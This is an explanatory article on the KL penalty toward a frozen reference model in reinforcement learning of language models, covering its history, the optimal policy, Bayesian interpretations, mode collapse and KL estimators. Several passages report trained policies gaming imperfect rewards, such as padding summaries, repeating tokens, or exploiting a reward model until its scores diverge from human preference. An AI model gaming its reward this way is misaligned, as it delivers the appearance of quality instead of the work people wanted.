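# The per-token KL penalty toward a frozen reference model in reinforcement learning of language models

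## Language models, reinforcement learning and the reference model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a very large corpus. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. During this stage, many developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and penalise the model being trained for moving its next-token probabilities away from the copy's. This penalty is called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

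Developers add the penalty because the score usually measures what they want imperfectly. A model trained only to raise the score can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. The reference model may have faults, but it writes recognisable language, so keeping the trained model close to it is a simple safeguard.

### How a language model writes

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind some of the earliest work on this penalty, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token, appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

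π(y | x) = π(y₁ | c₁) · π(y₂ | c₂) · … · π(y_T | c_T)

Here π is the model and cₜ is the context, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before yₜ. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms and add them. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01. Their *log-probabilities* are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to about −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*.

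The penalty is calculated from the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model assign to the same token in the same context. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, the *log-ratio* is log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69 nats. Adding the log-ratios of all the tokens gives the log-ratio of the whole response.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) surveys the general theory, in which an agent picks actions according to a *policy* and the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, given the text so far. The policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability.

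Suppose the prompt is a maths question and the policy writes four answers, one of them right. A checker awards 1 to the right answer and 0 to the others. The raw reward is a poor guide to how the policy should change, because a reward of 1 on a question it always gets right adds no information. A better guide is the *advantage*, which is how much better a response did than the policy could expect on that prompt. One simple estimate subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43). The right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

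A *policy-gradient* update moves the weights θ in the direction

g = average over sampled tokens of Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ)

where Aₜ is the advantage and the ∇ term is the direction in weight space that raises that token's log-probability fastest. Tokens from the right answer become more likely and tokens from the wrong answers less likely. The formula has no way to tell which tokens made the answer right. With one reward for the whole response, every token in it can carry the same advantage, filler included. The policy then writes fresh responses and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

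The reward comes from one of two kinds of source. One is a *reward model*, a second neural network trained to predict human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a network to score each summary, so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. Such a network predicts human judgements imperfectly. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained against this network can gain reward by padding its summaries.

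A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known final answer. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats training on such rewards as the newest branch of post-training, separate from training on human preferences. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, Lambert explains that the KL penalty now plays a smaller role because a policy has much less to exploit in an answer check than in a learned reward model.

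Two algorithms recur throughout the literature on the penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, PPO. It takes several update steps on each batch of sampled text and limits the incentive to change the policy on that batch. It computes advantages with a *value function*, another learned network, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in the text. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the value function and the reward model were each as large as the policy. With the reference model, such a run involves four networks of similar size.

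Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response against the group's mean and standard deviation, as in the maths example above. The DeepSeek team used groups of 64 for their 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on updates and includes a KL penalty toward a reference model in its standard formula.

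### KL divergence in two directions, and the objective

Take one position in a response, where the policy π and the reference model π_ref each have a distribution over the next token v. The divergence between them is an average log-ratio, and it matters whose probabilities do the averaging:

reverse KL: KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(v) · log[π(v) / π_ref(v)]

forward KL: KL(π_ref || π) = Σ π_ref(v) · log[π_ref(v) / π(v)]

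Both divergences are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they can behave very differently. In this example, the text so far is "The sky today is" and only three tokens are possible. The table gives the probabilities for the reference model and for two policies that have moved away from it, with the divergences in nats.

| | "sunny" | "cloudy" | "purple" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
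|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that abandons "cloudy" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Policy that takes up "purple" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL penalises a policy lightly for narrowing its range of outputs and heavily for favouring tokens that are improbable under the reference model. Forward KL has the opposite bias. If a policy dropped half of the reference model's probability mass and rescaled the rest proportionally, its reverse KL would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Reverse KL is usually called *mode-seeking* and forward KL *mass-covering*. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of example texts minimises a forward KL, because the samples come from the data and the model must assign some probability to all of them.

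The penalty in reinforcement learning is typically the reverse KL divergence, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes in its account of GRPO. Reverse KL is appealing partly because it is an average over text generated by the policy, which training already produces. To estimate it, the trainer only needs to run the reference model over the same tokens and compare the two models' log-probabilities.

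Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses (*sequence KL*) equals the expected sum of the divergences at each position (*token KL*). The objective can therefore refer to whole responses while the bookkeeping runs token by token:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The number β is the *KL coefficient*, and each nat of divergence subtracts β units of reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled their reward to have variance 1 on the reference model's samples, so β is the penalty per nat in standard deviations of that reward. They set β to 0.1 when training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and to 0.03 for Reddit posts.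 With β at 0.1, a summary with a log-ratio of 10 nats needed an extra standard deviation of reward to offset the penalty.

The KL-penalized objective has a known optimum, which is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats training as an approximation to a Bayesian update.

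Subtracting the reverse KL is the same as adding the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) and the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's text. The entropy term rewards variety. The log-probability term rewards text to which the reference model gives high probability, and by itself it would push the policy toward the single most probable continuation.

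### The penalty as distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token distributions of another, the teacher. In the older form, the student learns from a fixed dataset generated by the teacher, which minimises a forward KL. In *on-policy* distillation, the student generates the text, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and training reduces KL(student || teacher). Lambert writes out this second formula, which is the same as the KL penalty if the policy is the student and the reference model is the teacher.

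Distillation normally trains a student to match a different model, often a larger and better one. With the KL penalty, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before reinforcement learning. The student and teacher are identical at the first step, so the divergence is zero and the penalty has no effect. Once the reward has changed the policy, each update combines a push toward higher reward with a pull back toward the reference model. If the reward were removed halfway through a run and the penalty kept, the rest of training would be distillation back toward the starting model.

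As a teacher, the reference model can provide only the information in its probabilities. It has had none of the reinforcement learning, so those probabilities don't show whether a departure from them is an improvement. An unusual but correct step in a proof receives the same penalty as gibberish with the same log-ratio.

### The reference model and the previous policy

Like the KL penalty, PPO restrains the current policy by comparing it with an older one, so the two restraints are easy to confuse. PPO uses the *previous policy*, the version that wrote the current batch, which is replaced at every round of sampling. The KL penalty instead uses the reference model, which stays fixed.

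PPO limits policy changes using the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the previous one. Once the ratio has moved more than a set fraction ε from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε. The limit is meant to keep training stable, because text from the old policy is a reliable guide only to policies close to it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, this clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged a normalised score of 0.82, while the same method with no limit averaged −0.39 and did worse than a random policy on one task.

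PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves over many rounds. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by a fifth every round, which is within PPO's range, it reaches 0.06 after ten rounds and 0.95 after twenty-five without clipping ever taking effect. Over those twenty-five rounds, the log-ratio against the reference model rises from zero to more than 4.5 nats, and a penalty based on it grows throughout.

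The notation adds to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also used β for the coefficient of a KL penalty that they tested in PPO in place of clipping. That penalty measured divergence from the previous policy, and it did somewhat worse than clipping, with a best score of 0.74. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) still presents PPO with a formula of this kind, so a reader who sees "PPO with a KL penalty" has to check which model the current policy is compared with. GRPO's formula contains both restraints, with the previous policy in the clipped ratio and the reference model in the KL term.

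### From melodies to InstructGPT

The method is older than large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Earlier KL-control algorithms had used the previous iteration's policy or a uniform distribution as the prior. Jaques and colleagues instead trained a small recurrent network on melodies from a corpus of 30,000 songs and froze a copy as the prior. They then applied reinforcement learning to the network, with hand-written rules of music theory as the reward.

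They used the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied. They considered their rules an incomplete description of good music and relied on the data for the rest. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero. A comparison network with the rules as its only reward drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65. This is a probability of 0.026, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The networks whose training used the frozen copy all stayed above that level. One of them added the copy's log-probability to the reward but left out the entropy term. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best full KL version, so the melody experiment is weak evidence that the entropy term helps. In a second experiment, on molecules, the team found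 that a network could collect reward by writing the letter N repeatedly or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms. They added further penalties to the reward to discourage this.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended the penalty to pretrained language models and to rewards learned from human comparisons. They write that it serves as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and forms part of the task definition in their story-continuation tasks. In those tasks, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the team relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance. In a run without the penalty, with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, one continuation reads "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus produced text no better, which suggests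 that the penalty helps mainly by keeping the policy close to the reference model. For some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target, such as 10 nats over a 24-token continuation.

A bug in the same project showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL term, so the run optimised for bad ratings while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was responding to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text.

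Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Their reference model was the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. They say the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. Coherence is no longer listed as a purpose, presumably because their labellers judged the whole summary and not just its style. They also used a range of β values to train policies against an early reward model. Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

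*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Training included a per-token KL penalty toward the supervised model, whose only remaining purpose was to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. Jaques and colleagues had started from the aim of preserving what the model had learned from data. For InstructGPT, the team pursued that aim partly by mixing pretraining text into the updates, after performance had dropped on public benchmarks.

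Four projects had thus used the same formula and given four different lists of reasons for it. Two months after the InstructGPT paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* observed that the penalty was popular but the motivation for it was still not widely understood. Later projects have differed on whether to keep it. *DeepSeekMath* used the penalty for mathematical reasoning, with β at 0.04, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives GRPO with a KL term as the standard form for verifiable rewards. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, found that the penalty mainly hindered training, since the developers expected the model to end up far from where it began. According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents leave it out.

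## What the penalised objective asks the model to become

For each prompt, the exact solution to the penalised objective is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). Real training only approximates this distribution, but it is still worth working out because more compute or better optimisation cannot fix a fault in the optimum.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written as a sum over the possible responses y, the objective is

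J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)])

This is almost a reverse KL. The obstacle is that the quantities in square brackets don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't a probability distribution. Call their total Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

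Replacing the square bracket with Z · π*(y) then brings out a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, its score is β log Z, and every other policy falls short by β times its reverse KL from π*. Maximising the penalised reward and minimising the divergence from π* are the same problem. (The penalty itself measures divergence from π_ref, which is a different quantity.)

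Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence also holds within any restricted set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent. If the network can't represent π*, its best policy is the representable one with the smallest reverse KL from π*. That policy may be quite different from π*.

The formula can also be solved for a reward that makes any chosen distribution p the exact optimum, as long as p gives no probability to responses the reference model excludes. One such reward is β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this construction on a toy problem with two Gaussian peaks, where the reward is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The optimum therefore depends on the reward, the reference model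 and β together, not on the penalty alone.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is wrong and earns 0, while B and C are right and earn 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of each right answer by e, about 2.72, which makes the weights 0.70, 0.68 and 0.14. Dividing by their total, 1.52, gives the second row of the table. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, about 55. The last row uses β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

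| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Expected reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Optimum at β = 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

At β = 0.25 the optimum scores 0.96 − 0.25 × 1.00, or about 0.71. The reference model incurs no penalty and scores 0.30. The gap of 0.41 equals 0.25 times the reference model's reverse KL from the optimum (1.64 nats), which matches the derivation.

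B is five times as probable as C in every row because the two responses earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, but never from B to C. Even if C used an unusual and valuable method, it would still be only a fifth as probable as B at the optimum. *SAGE* (2026) criticises training on verifiable rewards because rare correct responses that might embody a different reasoning strategy stay rare.

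A fourth response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, because its weight is the reference probability times the multiplier. Language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros are mostly a theoretical case, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. At β = 0.04, an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a reward of 1 would still have a weight of only about 10⁻¹⁹.

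The wrong answer also keeps some probability at every positive β. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman gives the optimum's accuracy in closed form. If the reference model is right with probability a, the optimum is right with probability

a · exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a · exp(1/β))

On hard prompts the remaining error can be large. If the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts and β is 0.25, the optimal policy is right only about 5% of the time. Dymetman calculates that an optimum with 90% accuracy needs a β of 0.23 when the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 when it is right half the time. Using a single β for a whole training set therefore sets a different target accuracy for each prompt, and the target is lowest where the reference model is weakest. This is one reason some schemes apply the penalty to only some responses.

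As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Here it gives B a probability of 0.83 and C a probability of 0.17. Among policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL from the reference model, at −log 0.30, or 1.20 nats. Without a penalty, a policy that always answers B would earn the same reward. Any positive β favours the filtered model, but at β = 0.04 its advantage is only 0.007 units of reward.

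### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a right answer are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. At β = 1 the reward multiplies these odds by 2.72, to 1.17, which corresponds to a probability of 0.54. At β = 0.25 it multiplies them by 55. A smaller β therefore makes each unit of reward stronger evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, and a penalty near zero corresponds to taking the reward as absolute truth.

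The Bayesian reading is literal for some rewards. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then exp(r) is a real probability, and π* is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. Exponentiating a reward model's score doesn't give a real probability, so treating the result as a likelihood is only a convention. Korbak and colleagues note that there are other ways to turn preferences into a target distribution.

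Minimising KL(π || π*) over the policies that a network can represent is *variational inference*, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute exactly. This view separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it, a distinction that is easy to miss when the objective is described in terms of reward and penalty. Training is only one way to approximate the target. For a ban on swearing, a developer could sample from the reference model and discard every response that contains a swear word, which yields the filtered model without training. A developer could use this to check whether a target is any good before training toward it.

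Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to explain why the penalty is necessary. When a single response has the highest reward, the policy that maximises plain reward always produces that response. They note that better exploration or a perfect reward function wouldn't help, because this policy is the optimum. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximising reward without the divergence leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. This argument is less convincing than the mathematics. The identity runs in both directions, so penalised training is as much reward maximisation as inference, and a preference for either description has to rest on its usefulness.

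The authors acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. It also does not explain an earlier finding that reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. The optima come close to that pattern. For small departures from the reference model, the gain in expected reward is approximately σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. In the three-response example at β = 1, this formula gives a gain of 0.23, and the true gain is 0.24. But a policy partway through training isn't at an optimum, so this only partly explains the finding.

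### Objections to the Bayesian reading

When a version of the paper appeared on an online forum, one commenter objected that the ideal policy often has no randomness, because a model should give whichever answer looks best given what it knows. Anyone who wants varied answers can reward variety directly, for example by scoring an answer lower the more it resembles earlier ones. In this commenter's view, staying close to the distribution of web text is a hack, useful mainly for keeping exploration going and for changing the policy slowly enough that the reward model remains accurate. Another commenter gave the example of a maze, where the shortest path is better than a spread of fairly short ones.

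Most of the replies argued that rewards are imperfect. Text written by people carries information about human knowledge and values that a reward model may have missed, so a Bayesian would keep the prior rather than trust the reward blindly. The paper adds that a full distribution is useful even to someone who needs only one output, because it can be used to measure the model's uncertainty and because methods that combine many samples often beat the single most probable response. These are good reasons to keep the prior when the reward comes from a learned model, but they are weaker when a reliable checker marks final answers, because the reference model then adds little information about which answers are correct.

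Commenters also asked about models that act in an environment, such as by querying a search engine or talking to a person. One reply conceded much of the point. In that setting the policy is a separate distribution for each situation, and collapsing onto the best action in each situation is arguably what one wants. The disagreement is then about whether the language model is supposed to be a decision-maker or a model of text. The algebra still applies to agents, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for their whole trajectories. But when the environment is random, reweighting trajectories by reward also raises the probability of lucky events that the policy cannot control, such as a search engine happening to return the right page.

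A more practical objection was that, at the light levels of optimisation then common, any method that limits how much the policy changes would work, so PPO's limit on each update might be enough without an explicit penalty. The reply was that such methods are implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the objection some support, noting that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold. But PPO's limit has no fixed prior, so without a stopping rule it doesn't define the posterior π*.

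### Whether the objective is designed to collapse

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; revised version at ICLR 2026) starts from the same formula for π* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of "collapse". GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a distribution *multimodal* if all high-reward responses have high probability, and they count anything less as a failure of diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a far weaker standard to prove that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It requires only that the optimum give every response a nonzero probability, which it does whenever the reference model does. A correct response with a probability of one in a billion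 would meet this standard, though users would almost never see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two responses at a time, because Z then cancels:

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

If two responses are equally probable under the reference model, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on their difference in reward, which a small β magnifies. With β at 0.001, which has been described as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Training can therefore all but eliminate one of two summaries that are nearly equal in merit. In this case the objective itself causes the collapse, so a better optimiser would only reach it sooner.

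If the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model at every β, as with B and C in the example. This covers most training on verifiable rewards. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more probable. In one simulation, two clusters of outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the higher-reward cluster was less probable under the reference model (log-probability −5.95, compared with −4.05 for the other). The formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

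Switching to a forward KL penalty, which many people expect to preserve variety, still leaves equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as under the reference model. The optimum becomes β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, this gives 0.16, 0.70 and 0.14. The wrong answer keeps more probability than under reverse KL, and the two right answers are still at 5 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. They argue that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe what happens when the policy is too simple to match its target, as when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A sufficiently flexible policy can match a target with many peaks under either divergence.

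Their argument for equal rewards has a limit, however. If the reference model strongly favours one correct answer, so does the optimum, so training will never correct the imbalance, though the optimum doesn't make it worse. Researchers have found that models trained on verifiable rewards sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts at each problem. With right-or-wrong rewards, the exact optimum is at least as likely as the reference model to be right on every prompt, so something must go wrong before training reaches it.

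Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, regard the filtered model as the ideal target and blame the reverse KL for steering the policy toward only part of it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They trained it directly toward the filtered model, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Near the forward end, the prover solved more of the test problems within 256 attempts than any rival method, including GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1). Near the reverse end, it had the best success rate on a single attempt. The choice of divergence therefore affected how a real network performed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model is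 flexible enough to match its target under either one.

Dymetman shows how this can happen in a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't represent the filtered model, in which the last token depends on the first. But it can easily learn to repeat a token. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would put about 49% on the other six correct sequences. A more capable policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when training began from the reference model with a small β. Starting from a solution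 at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depends on the path of training as well as the objective.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising expected reward, with the KL term only opposing it. That fits the toy model, where the collapse worsened as β fell. The two main diagnoses are compatible if they apply to different cases. The target itself is narrow when rewards are graded and β is small. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target is only as lopsided as the reference model, and any further loss of variety comes from approximating that target.

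### Changing the target

The remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues is to alter the rewards so that the optimum treats all good responses alike. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor z the good response in the batch that is most probable under the reference model. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

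Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. C is five times rarer than B, so its reward rises by 0.25 × log 5 to 1.40. The new optimum assigns probability 0.025 to A and 0.49 to each of B and C.

The first test of MARA used a task with two correct answers, in which a 3-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-3B) earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties at a range of β values, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the original model already favoured. Many MARA runs produced the two answers about equally often and still learned the format. The theory only partly explains the ordinary runs, because equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio between the two answers. Their complete collapse again points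 to a problem in training as well as in the target.

Results on harder tasks were more modest. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model (Qwen3-1.7B) on open-ended user prompts with a learned reward model, and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another common policy-gradient method. A separate reward model scored MARA at 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, against 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, with standard errors of around 0.1. MARA averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the model before training. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version shows much sign of a real gain. On a measure based on differences in meaning, MARA did no better than the ordinary methods, and all the trained models scored below the original. In a drug-design task, MARA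 raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules found within a fixed budget of evaluations from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of broad structural families fell from 67 to 59.

MARA also loses some of the protection that the penalty was meant to provide. For responses above the threshold, the added reward exactly cancels the reference model's part of the penalty and leaves only an entropy bonus, which Ziegler and colleagues had found to be a poor substitute for the KL term. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, pages of nonsense followed by the correct answer count as a good response, and there are vastly more such texts than sensible solutions. The MARA optimum would spread its probability evenly over all of them. Training may never come near that optimum, because it samples from a policy that starts out fluent, but the method depends heavily on a reward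 that gives bad text a low score without help from the reference model.

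## Estimating the divergence from token log-probabilities

The penalty is an average over every response the policy could write, and there are too many to list. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens. A trainer therefore estimates the divergence from the few responses the policy has just written. Some estimates use only the two models' probabilities for the tokens that appear in the text. Others use more of each next-token distribution, which takes more memory but makes the estimate vary less.

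### What the trainer computes

After the policy generates a response, the trainer runs the frozen reference model over the prompt and response. Generation took one forward pass per token, but a single pass now gives the reference model's next-token distribution at every position. The trainer then computes the log-ratio for the chosen token at each position, which takes about half a dozen lines in the code Lambert shows. The sum of these log-ratios estimates the sequence KL from a single response.

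A single log-ratio is a crude estimate of the token KL at its position, because the token KL averages over the whole vocabulary and the sample supplies one term. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that need nothing beyond the sampled token's two probabilities. With r = π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −log r

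k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

So k1 is the log-ratio. The table shows one position with three possible tokens, where the true reverse KL is 0.203 nats. The averages and standard deviations weight each token by its probability under the policy.

| Token | Policy | Reference | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
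| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average | | | 1 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.203 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

### Why k1 and k3 have the right average

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over many draws equals the true value. The k1 estimate is unbiased because reverse KL is defined as the average log-ratio under the policy.

Individual values of k1 can still be negative, as they are for about one draw in five in the example. Raising the probability of A lowers the probability of other tokens, and the log-ratio is negative whenever the policy samples a token that it makes less likely than the reference model does. The average must include these negative values, because token A alone contributes 0.80 × 0.470 = 0.376, and B and C bring the total down to 0.203.

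The argument for k3 needs one more fact, which is that r itself averages to 1:

Σ π(v) · π_ref(v)/π(v) = Σ π_ref(v) = 1

So r − 1 has an average of zero, and adding it to k1 leaves the average unchanged. Statisticians call such an added term a *control variate*. It reduces the variation in the estimate because r − 1 tends to be high where k1 is low. In the example, r − 1 is −0.375 for A, +1 for B and +3 for C, which offsets much of the variation in k1. The sum, r − 1 − log r, is also never negative, because log r is never greater than r − 1.

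Adding λ(r − 1) for any λ would also leave the average unchanged. Schulman chose λ = 1 because it guarantees a non-negative estimate, whereas the best λ, the one that minimizes the variance, depends on the two distributions and is hard to calculate. In the example, the best λ is 0.64, which would cut the standard deviation to 0.13 but make B's estimate slightly negative. The variance is a parabola in λ, so k3 (λ = 1) is less noisy than k1 (λ = 0) only if the best λ is above one half.

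The k2 formula is the least noisy of the three here, but its average is 15% too low, and more samples won't correct that. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this average as half the sum of the log-ratio's variance and the squared KL, which in the example is (0.304 + 0.041)/2 = 0.172.

### How much noise each formula adds

The advantage of k3 is largest when the two models nearly agree. For a small log-ratio d, k1 equals d, while k2 and k3 are both close to d²/2. Log-ratios of ±0.01 give k1 values of ±0.01, which have to cancel across many tokens, but k3 values of about 0.00005.

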